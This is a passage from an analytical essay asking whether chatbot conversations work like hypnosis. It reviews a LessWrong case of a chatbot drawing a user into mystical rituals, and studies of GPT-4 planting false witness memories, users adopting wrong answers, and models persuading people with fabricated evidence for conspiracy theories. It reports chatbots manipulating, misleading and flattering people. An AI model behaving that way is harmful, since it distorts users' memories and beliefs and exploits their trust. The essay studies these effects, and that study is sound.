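Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, make the most detailed comparison. They argue that hypnotised people and language models both respond automatically, by completing patterns, and that both monitor their own output poorly. A hypnotised person may therefore invent a reason for what she has just done, and a model may generate a fictitious court case. Both also depend heavily on the immediate context, so a suggestion or prompt can outweigh what the person knows or the model has learned. Riva and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is only functional and that a model has no inner experience. They also treat it as fairly well established that hypnosis weakens the brain's self-monitoring, although researchers still disagree about what hypnosis does to the brain.

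In this comparison, the user acts as the hypnotist and the prompt as the suggestion. Riva and colleagues also warn that people tend to read understanding, intentions and even consciousness into a model's output, and can become attached to it as a result. They contrast this with hypnotherapy, where client and therapist deliberately work out together what an experience meant. Their warning seems sensible, but it is about misjudging what a chatbot is, and a person who mistakes a chatbot for a friend could still fail every item on the Stanford scale of hypnotic susceptibility.

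### A transcript that reads like hypnosis

The most direct argument that chatbot conversations resemble hypnosis comes from Adele Lopez, who writes on the internet forum LessWrong. Her September 2025 post, *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes users who came to see a chatbot as a mystical being and spread its writings online. She had recorded 115 cases on Reddit but found hardly any transcripts showing how such a relationship began. In a follow-up post in October 2025, she analysed one that did. The conversation started on 1 July 2025 and, according to *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, ran to about 100,000 words over a few weeks. The user seems to have had a free ChatGPT account, so Lopez thinks the model was very likely OpenAI's GPT-4o.

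The user opened with a short prompt that Lopez tentatively traces to an online spiritual community. The chatbot then took on the character of a hidden, deeper layer of itself. When the user asked what it knew about him, it made guesses like a fortune-teller's, most of which could apply to almost anyone, a technique Lopez calls cold reading. It then turned one of the user's childhood memories into a sort of myth. It went on to introduce one lost part of his personality after another, tell a story about each, and announce that the part had rejoined him. Some replies included a small ritual for calling the part back later. The first parts were fairly innocuous, but later ones were supposed to reshape his identity, and he accepted one such change without question.

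Lopez considers these cycles a form of hypnotic suggestion and compares them to the way patients once "recovered" memories of satanic abuse that had never happened. She thinks one ritual follows the pattern of a trance induction, with instructions about breathing and things to visualise. She has some experience with hypnosis, having taught it to herself about ten years ago and made a man at a LessWrong gathering feel that he couldn't lift his hand from a table. But she also writes that tone and cadence are most of the technique, and a written reply has no voice. A text can also follow the pattern of an induction without hypnotising the reader.

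One exchange in the transcript does look like a response to suggestion. The chatbot mentioned tightness in the throat, and the user later complained of a tight throat when he described holding back what he wanted to say. This resembles the parent's itching scalp. As Lopez acknowledges, the user might have described the feeling that way anyway. Even if the chatbot's reply caused the feeling, one response doesn't show that he had become more suggestible than he was on 1 July.

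He also did things because of the conversation. He touched a tree on the chatbot's behalf after a reply invited him to, and the next reply stated that the chatbot had felt it. He set up a fundraising page, which raised nothing, and promoted the project on Reddit and LinkedIn. When the magic seemed to work for other people but not for him, he suspected they had hacked his chat and stolen his rituals. Lopez thinks he was close to realising that the magic wasn't real, but the chatbot then explained the failure away with a story. His actions are troubling, but Orne and Evans's experiment with the snake showed that obedience isn't in itself a sign of hypnosis.

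Lopez thinks the chatbot changed the user's idea of what kind of person he was, at a moment when he was emotional, and she relies on this more than on trance to explain what happened. In her view, people who see themselves differently go on to act differently, for what feel like their own reasons. If she is right, his experience was in one respect the opposite of hypnosis, in which people typically feel that the response happened to them.

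This is also a single transcript, which Lopez found because the user had promoted it online. She describes the chatbot as notably less manipulative in a couple of other transcripts she had from people with delusions or mania. Nobody assessed the user, and Lopez points out that she isn't a professional psychologist. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, she adds that the user's saved instructions or earlier chats may have influenced the replies. She later found a prompt, linked to a chatbot character she knew from earlier research, that spelled out steps much like the cycles she had identified. She took this as a sign that the manipulation might have been deliberate, but accepts that a human user could have played a large part in devising the technique.

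The opening prompt alone doesn't reliably reproduce what happened in July. Lopez tried it on a newer version of ChatGPT with memory turned off, and the character that appeared felt much the same to her, though it presented itself more explicitly as part of a story. A reader tried the prompt on one version of GPT-4o, which mostly ignored it. On another version, the reader had one conversation that felt like therapy and, after turning up the randomness setting, a second that seemed like an attempt at hypnotism.

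### Was the chatbot playing a part?

One commenter on the October post had a simpler explanation, that the chatbot was writing fiction with someone who seemed to enjoy it. Early on, it described the character as real only in the sense of a useful fiction. It produced the fortune-teller's guesses because the user had asked it to guess personal things about him, and it warned him that they were guesses. When he asked for more detail, it invented more, and when he brought up UFOs, it added them to the story. The commenter compared this to two people who agree to play master and slave by text message, until one forgets it is a game. The commenter thought people should be warned not to start a role-play and then take it for real, but saw no need to attribute hidden motives to the chatbot.

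Lopez replied that she mostly agreed about how the character had come about, but was concerned about what happened once it was clear that the user believed in it. She argued that a chatbot that keeps playing a manipulative character after that point is in effect manipulating a real person. A more capable model that came to play the character just as innocently would be better at manipulating the user.

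They disagree mainly about whether the chatbot had something like an intention, but a suggestion can work without one. A horror film can make people check behind the shower curtain even though nobody meant them to believe in the murderer. If the user was steering the story, as the commenter suggests, the replies partly gave him what he already wanted, so his belief in them is weaker evidence that the chatbot influenced him. Lopez would presumably answer that he supplied very few of the details, one of which was the name of an imaginary companion. In that respect, the conversation was closer to a hypnotist's script than to the jointly constructed delusions that Augustin and colleagues describe.

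Interpreting the user's behaviour as role-play also doesn't rule out a resemblance to hypnosis. Under Spanos's social-role theory, a user who starts by playing along and comes to believe may be doing much the same thing as a hypnotised person. This is speculative, and confirming it would require knowing how the user experienced the rituals, which a transcript can't show.

### A trance or a manic episode?

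At least one user has reported becoming more suggestible. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a user called "spartacus" described spending April to late June in an altered state after trying to study chatbot personas. Spartacus had passed transcripts from one model to another, condensed the resulting character into a short text, and used that text to "ritually invoke" the character in new chats. The altered state began around that time. Spartacus listed "increased suggestibility" first among its effects, followed by talkativeness, energy and creativity, along with grandiose delusions and a feeling that the AI was connected directly to spartacus's brain. Spartacus ate very little, hardly slept, and felt no pain after breaking an arm while skateboarding.

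Spartacus's first theory was that this was a hypnotic trance lasting months. Some details fit. It began with a ritual, and spartacus later made up a phrase to end the state, "The moon is cheese", as a reminder that the chatbot would agree with anything. Hypnotists also use set phrases to bring people back. But hypnosis normally reduces pain after a suggestion that it will, and spartacus didn't mention any suggestion that a broken arm wouldn't hurt. Spartacus also recorded bursts of theta waves with a brain-wave headset while deliberately bringing the state back, but these don't help much, since no brain recording can yet identify hypnosis.

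Another reader replied that the whole description was textbook mania, including the belief that nothing like it had ever happened before. The reader urged spartacus to see a psychologist and warned that saying an exit phrase would not end a manic episode. Spartacus then remembered buying piles of books on mathematics and the occult, and agreed. "Hypnosis is actually a poor fit for the symptoms," spartacus wrote, because trances are short, apart from the effects of posthypnotic suggestion, while mania can last for weeks or months and leave people exhausted. A doctoral student in clinical psychology added that mania and psychosis can occur together, and that nobody could make a diagnosis from a comment.

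Spartacus didn't stick entirely to this conclusion. In a later comment, spartacus called the episode "mania plus other stuff", including a loss of voluntary control over movement, and compared it to shamanism. Spartacus gave up the claim of having been in a hypnotic trance but still described the chatbot's style as hypnotic, with affirmations like those people use in self-hypnosis.

The account is valuable because it is detailed and its author publicly changed their mind, but it can't establish that suggestibility rose. Spartacus took no suggestibility test before or during the episode, and someone with grandiose delusions is poorly placed to judge. Spartacus was also short of sleep because of work. Even if suggestibility did rise, the chatbot may not have been the cause. Morrin and colleagues, who have seen reports of other users whose episodes resembled mania, caution that heavy chatbot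 use may sometimes result from a developing illness. A person who is becoming manic has more energy, sleeps less and talks more, and may have only a chatbot to talk to at night.

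## Do people take on false details that a chatbot suggests?

Experiments can show whether people accept false information from a chatbot, though nobody can check whether spartacus became more suggestible. Psychologists have a standard procedure for testing whether people accept false details, called the misinformation experiment. Participants witness an event, usually on film. Some then read a misleading account of it or answer questions worded as if a false detail were true, and afterwards everyone takes the same memory test. Participants who weren't given the false detail sometimes report it too, because they guess or misremember. The misinformation effect is therefore the difference in how often the two groups report it.

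A small change in a question's wording can change what people report about an event. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes a classic experiment in which Loftus and Palmer asked people who had watched a video of a car accident how fast the cars were going. The answers depended on the verb in the question, such as "hit", "bumped" or "contacted". Other researchers have planted memories of whole events. In one experiment, 25% of participants came to report a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child, and in a recent, larger replication 35% did. An analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, found that 30% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened.

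Chan and colleagues, who include the same Elizabeth Loftus, used a chatbot to plant much smaller details.

### The robbers who came by car

Researchers showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. Everyone played Pac-Man for a while and then joined one of four groups of 50. The control group received no misleading questions. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group answered the same questions in a chat window, where a scripted program moved on to the next question without comment. In the fourth group, the language model GPT-4 commented on each answer. The researchers told both chat groups that they were talking to an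 AI police chatbot.

If someone agreed that there had been a camera where the car stopped, GPT-4's reply confirmed this, added that the camera had probably filmed it, and praised the person's attention to detail.

After another short break, everyone answered 25 questions about the video on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions were about the false details, and Chan and colleagues counted any answer above 4 on these as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the questions again. The table shows the average number of false memories, out of five.

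| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Misleading survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot (GPT-4) | 1.82 | 1.84 |

On the day, the people who had talked to GPT-4 had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. They averaged 1.82 false memories out of a possible five, or 36.4%. This is the share of details, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. At least 36.4% of these users must have had one or more false memories, and the proportion was probably a good deal higher.

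### What did GPT-4's comments add?

The survey contained the same false details as the chatbot interviews, so it shows the effect of misleading questions alone. These questions doubled the number of false memories compared with the control group. The generative chatbot produced 0.74 more false memories than the survey. This difference reflects the combined effect of everything the conversation added, including the chat window, the idea of a police interviewer and the comments on people's answers.

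Comparing the two chatbots better isolates the effect of the comments, because the scripted one also had a chat window and claimed to belong to the police. The best estimate is that a responsive chatbot's comments on their answers led people to accept about half a false detail more out of five (0.48, p = 0.04, just under the usual threshold for significance). With 50 people in each group, though, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. False memories did not differ reliably between the scripted chatbot and the survey.

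GPT-4 was following instructions to mislead people. It told some participants that their mistakes were right, but it also contradicted participants who were right. One of them, asked about the robber with the tattoo, replied that they weren't sure there was one. No robber had a tattoo. GPT-4 replied that this answer didn't match the records and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported having seen a tattoo. Chan and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a critical factor, but it doesn't explain this case, because GPT-4 disagreed with the participant. Its reply was more like the criticism that examiners give halfway through the Gudjonsson scale.

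The comments also repeated the false details, so people in the GPT-4 group read about the robbers' car more often than people in the scripted group. Earlier research had shown that repetition alone makes people more likely to remember something false. To separate the effects of repetition and approval, the researchers would have needed another scripted chatbot that repeated each detail without judging the answer.

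The experiment also did not include a human interviewer, and a police officer who praised the same mistakes might have had just as much influence as GPT-4. Earlier studies of witness interviews had found that confirming people's wrong answers increases false memories. Loftus told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." In an earlier experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did.

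### Did people remember the car, or take the chatbot's word for it?

Someone who reads that police records mention a tattoo has a reason to answer "yes" when asked about it, even if they can't picture one. Chan and colleagues asked people what they had seen, which should discourage such answers, but ratings on a seven-point scale can't rule them out. It would have helped to tell participants before the test that the interviewer had made things up, because those who were only deferring to the police would then have had no reason to continue.

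The confidence scores don't settle this. Chan and colleagues scored confidence from 0 to 3 according to how far an answer lay above the middle of the scale. The average on the day was 1.02 in the GPT-4 group, 0.84 in the survey group, 0.81 in the scripted chatbot group and 0.48 in the control group. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so most of these averages must include zeros for people who had no false memories. The misled groups may therefore have averaged higher than the control group partly because more people in them had false memories. On the day, the GPT-4 group did not differ reliably from the other two misled groups. A week later, its average was 1.12, reliably higher than the scripted group's 0.79.

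Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories from the generative chatbot lasted. Their number stayed almost the same for a week, but false memories increased in the other groups. On the first day, the GPT-4 group averaged 0.74 more false memories than the survey group and 1.28 more than the control group. A week later, the differences were 0.38 and 0.82. False memories in the control group had nearly doubled, although nobody had interviewed them. The questionnaire they answered on the first day seems to have acted as weak misinformation. It asked whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, and a week later some of them may have remembered the tattoo but forgotten that it came from a question.

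The experiment gives little evidence about who is most at risk. People with less experience of chatbots formed more false memories, but so did people with more experience of AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that knowing about AI in general doesn't teach people how often chatbots are wrong. But the two measures probably overlap a lot, and putting overlapping measures into one statistical model can produce opposite results by accident. People's trust in the AI made no reliable difference. No one took a suggestibility test, so we don't know whether those who accepted the false detail of the car would also have scored high on the Gudjonsson scale.

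### False details in a chat about the news

In the robbery experiment the chatbot asked the questions, but most people who use chatbots ask the questions themselves or talk something over. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use, in which 180 people read a news article and some then discussed it with a chatbot. Loftus was again one of the researchers. The article was about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. Of the five groups of 36, one discussed the article with an honest chatbot and another with a chatbot that mixed false points in with the facts. Two more groups read AI-written summaries, one honest and one misleading, and the control group did neither. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o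 from August 2024.

*Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an unsigned online article about the experiment, quotes one of the misleading replies. After the participant mentioned regulation, the reply brought up rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, followed by a question about the participant's view of the balance between security and privacy. Anyone answering that question is thinking about privacy and is unlikely to ask where the rumour came from. Loftus told The Atlantic that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to alter a memory.

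Participants then answered yes, no or unsure when asked whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten were real and five were false. Those who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. According to the unsigned article, their rate of false memories was 2.92 times that of the control group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their summary that the misleading text also increased false memories. Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to distinguish from chance, so the text may have had no effect, which would make the contrast between conversation and text larger.

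A "yes" in this test could come from a mistake about the source. Someone who remembers reading about surveillance and wrongly assumes it was in the article has a false memory of the article, but may not have believed the rumour. The experiment ended with this test, so it can't show whether the mistakes lasted even a day.

In this experiment, people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in their answers than any other group that had read a summary or had a conversation. They were less confident than the groups given an honest summary or conversation even about points that were in the article. The robbery experiment found no such effect on confidence in accurate memories. The results may differ because the police chatbot kept telling people that their answers matched the evidence, while the news chatbot gave them a second version of the article to confuse with the first.

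The same group has also planted false memories without any conversation, which shows that a responsive partner isn't necessary. In an experiment that the MIT Media Lab summarises, 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images again or versions altered by AI. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. This ratio is smaller than in the chatbot experiments, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

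GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now old models. A newer one might be better at working a false detail into a conversation, or it might refuse instructions to mislead a witness. All three experiments also come from one circle of researchers, so the most useful next step would be for someone else to repeat one with a current model.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how carefully people guard their reasoning, rather than their memory, using seven problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

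In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 121 people solved the problems alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People who could consult it did so on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

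The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was wrong, so a wrong chatbot lowered their score by about 14 percentage points. The drop was probably larger for those who consulted it, since this average includes those who didn't. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, and those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

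Shaw and Nave then looked for conditions that made people more or less careful. A 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not make people follow wrong answers more often (72% with the limit, 75% without). Money and feedback together had more effect. In an online experiment with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and were told after each problem whether they had been right. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than simply distrusting it. Shaw and Nave didn't test payment and feedback separately, but feedback may have mattered more, since it let people discover that the chatbot made mistakes.

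Even so, having a wrong chatbot available reduced the paid participants' accuracy more. On a problem that everyone had to solve alone, they got 64% right and the unpaid participants 42%. When the chatbot was wrong, these figures fell to 46% and 31%. The drop was 19 percentage points for the paid group and 12 for the unpaid group, presumably because people who were trying harder had more correct answers to lose.

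People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Higher intelligence is also linked to lower interrogative suggestibility (giving way to leading questions), but not to direct suggestibility, the kind involved in hypnosis. So following a chatbot's errors, if it resembles either, looks more like giving way to leading questions. But people with higher scores may follow fewer mistakes simply because they are better at such problems and can see when an answer is wrong.

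"Surrender" may be too strong a word. Shaw and Nave inferred a lack of scrutiny mostly from the answers people gave, but someone could have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, which would be persuasion. Explanations do seem to matter. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models*, a 2025 experiment with 589 participants, people believed false headlines more when an AI called them true and explained why than when it only called them true. Following GPT-4o was also sensible for people who didn't know about the hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a system that is usually right isn't irrational.

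### Did anyone become more suggestible?

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured how people responded to false content that the AI had supplied. They didn't then test whether participants accepted a new suggestion from another source, such as a misleading leaflet or a leading question from a person, more readily than people who hadn't used the chatbot. The GPT-4 interview produced more false memories than the survey, but GPT-4 also repeated the false details, confirmed them and argued with people who doubted them. Stronger suggestion of this kind can produce more false memories even if people are no more suggestible than before.

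The honest chatbot in the news experiment provides slight evidence about whether conversation by itself makes people accept false details. If it did, people who chatted with the honest chatbot should also have said "yes" to many of the false points in the test. According to Hedrih, the honest groups and the control group accepted slightly fewer of these points than the people who had read the misleading summary, and many of the points would have seemed plausible. So there is no sign that chatting generally makes people accept more false details. But the groups were small, and a neutral list of questions with an "unsure" option puts very little pressure on people.

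However, the participants' loss of confidence in that experiment suggests that chatbots might make people more suggestible. Someone who is no longer sure what they read may more readily accept the next person's version of it, which would be a real increase in interrogative suggestibility. The researchers didn't test this because they didn't give participants another version.

The robbery experiment might still yield some evidence, because Chan and colleagues saved what participants typed and have published their data. If GPT-4's comments made people more suggestible during the interview, people should have accepted the later misleading questions more often than the early ones, and this increase should have been larger than with the scripted chatbot. Some questions are easier to fall for than others, but comparing the two chatbots would account for this because both asked the same questions.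 The comparison would only cover suggestions from the chatbot that people were already talking to.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) comes closer to showing a change in how people answer questions. People in its experiment were offered AI advice that was usually wrong and were rewarded for accuracy, and they became less willing to admit that they didn't know. The paper argues that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain this, because the tool was bad, but that argument works only if people could tell how bad it was. The result matters for suggestibility because a witness who answers "I don't know" to a misleading question hasn't accepted the false detail. If people stayed reluctant to say it after the AI was gone, and when a police officer was asking, they would be easier to mislead. The experiment didn't test this, because the AI's advice was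 available for the questions people answered.

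## Do chatbots persuade by argument or by weakening judgement?

Chatbots can get people to accept false details and can change opinions they have held for years. The obvious explanation is that chatbots argue well. Another possibility is that something about the conversation, such as its fluency or friendliness, makes people less critical, so that they would accept the conclusion even without the arguments. A simple test is to take away the chatbot's reasons. This should remove most of its effect if it works by argument, but make little difference if it works by suggestion, since a suggestion comes without reasons.

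### Taking away the facts

The best version of this test builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 Turbo tried to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. People who chat with an AI about something unrelated show almost no change in such experiments, so the content of the conversation evidently matters.

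A follow-up experiment, *Just the facts*, tested which part of the content matters. Its 1,297 participants each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The chatbot still reduced belief when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when it kept its replies short, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version with no detectable effect was one in which the chatbot tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

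This is the most direct evidence that chatbots persuade by argument. But if the eight groups were of similar size, each had only about 160 people, so the study could have missed a small effect of persuasion without evidence. The chatbot was also arguing against something its users believed, and a suggestion might fail then but succeed when it agrees with what the user already thinks.

Participants who felt persuaded mostly gave the chatbot's evidence as the reason. This is only weak support for persuasion by argument, because people don't always know what changed their minds. The effect was also larger among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, which is roughly a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. This finding is more informative, because there would be no obvious reason for the chatbot to affect these people more if it worked by suspending judgement.

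The chatbot's identity seems to matter less than its evidence. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people, some of whom were led to expect a human expert instead of an AI. According to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 45% of this group took the chatbot for a human. The conversations reduced belief whether people expected an expert or an AI, and the chatbot's tone made no measurable difference. In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), David Rand, one of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment, said that other follow-ups found the chatbot still worked when it didn't try to build rapport and when users were told that it wasn't neutral. It also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted AI.

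By contrast, the label matters a good deal in hypnosis. The comparison is imperfect because an expert is also an authority, so participants who thought they were talking to one may have deferred to them just as others deferred to the AI.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a conversation with a chatbot persuades people more than a list of facts does. The study took place in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when some Democrats thought the attempt was faked and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. One group discussed their theory with a chatbot, while others read a fact sheet or chatted about something irrelevant. In an earlier version of the paper, which covers 789 people, belief was 0.38 standard deviations lower after the conversation than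 in the comparison groups. A conversation may work better because the chatbot can answer each person's particular reason for believing the theory, which a fact sheet can't do. It might also make people less critical, but then the version without evidence in *Just the facts* should have had some effect.

### More claims, more persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments on political opinions, in which 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a chatbot. The researchers used 19 language models and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasive strategies. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

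Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points further than a control group. Models instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy, including storytelling. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging, did worse than the basic instruction. So did moral reframing, which presents the case in terms of the listener's own values. Giving the models information about the person they were talking to never added more than one point.

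Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the chatbot versions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

The chatbots were less accurate when told to use evidence. Under that instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may just be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. But this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of whether lying helps.

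Conversations were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A nine-minute conversation has room for more claims than a short message, so this doesn't show that the conversational format itself is more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of chatbots with skilled humans. The humans were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the chatbots moved people another 4.6 points. Most of the debaters then spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.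 Their score rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not reliable.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by only 7 points.

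This supports the view that the AI's advantage came from information. But the slower AI made about two thirds fewer claims and lost less than a third of its effect. Perhaps the first dozen claims produce most of the effect, or perhaps some of the effect doesn't depend on the number of claims. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the replies, so we can't attribute the whole loss to the missing claims.

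Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so the result is harder to attribute to AI's reputation. The advantage also extended to a small real decision, in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the professionals raised an extra 7 pence per person and the AI an extra 21. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

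Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

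### Why did an earlier review find no advantage for AI?

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) seems to contradict these results. It combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which means the chatbots persuaded people about as well as the humans did.

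The review also covers older and mostly simpler experiments. Its search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single written message instead of having a conversation. A human can spend as long as necessary on a single message, and an AI can't pile up claims if the message has to be short, so we would expect roughly the tie that Hackenburg and colleagues found when they slowed their AI down.

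The review provides only weak support for this explanation. On its own, whether people had a conversation or read one message made no reliable difference to how persuasive the AI was compared with humans. Conversation did appear to help the AI when the analysis also accounted for the model and the topic, but that analysis estimated five effects from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may have fitted noise. They also note that the studies almost never measured the psychological processes behind persuasion. Even a clear advantage for AI or for humans would therefore have been little evidence of whether people were responding to arguments.

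### Facts that people can't check

Facts may instead persuade people by making the chatbot seem authoritative. Someone who reads 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them, and may conclude that anyone who knows so much must be right. The content of the facts would then hardly matter, but removing them would still ruin the effect, because the chatbot would no longer seem so knowledgeable. So the result of *Just the facts* is evidence against suggestion without reasons, but it can't show whether people weigh the reasons or are merely impressed by them.

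People are bad at noticing when a chatbot's facts are false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and the table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

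| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the chatbot was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. In the debating experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

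Across the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side the chatbot took. We would expect this if they were deferring to the chatbot, and it resembles Shaw and Nave's finding about people who follow a chatbot's wrong answers. However, people who used AI often were harder to persuade.

Still, someone can reason well from a false fact. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o presented fabricated evidence for this, and their estimate rose to 99%. If the evidence had been real, a large increase would have been sensible. This person was misinformed, and perhaps too trusting, but may have been following the argument closely. After a second conversation in which the chatbot corrected the false claims, the estimate dropped to 10%.

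Corrections worked for most people, and on average they left participants believing the theory less than they had at the start. This looks like people responding to better evidence, but the correction also came from a chatbot, so people who believe whatever a confident chatbot told them last would also have changed their minds both times.

Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against them. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. The conversations contained nearly as many relevant, checkable claims as those with the standard version (12.0 on average, compared with 12.6). So people probably responded to what the claims said, not only to how many there were, though some of the accurate claims may have counted against the theory.

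A fourth experiment suggests that people who had been persuaded kept some of their caution. Three of the newer models it tested (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points even when the model was instructed to raise it. Participants also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. The three models that raised belief did not reliably increase the share of people willing to publish a post in favour, while debunking reduced this share by 24 percentage points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they might share in public. Such caution would be surprising if the conversation had stopped them from thinking critically, though they may just have been worried about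 looking foolish.

How quickly persuasion fades could also help distinguish the two explanations. Psychologists have found that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's long, rapid replies may have left people little chance to think of objections. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the humans', but 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is slight evidence against the idea that people were merely overwhelmed, though both remaining effects are so small that the comparison is imprecise.

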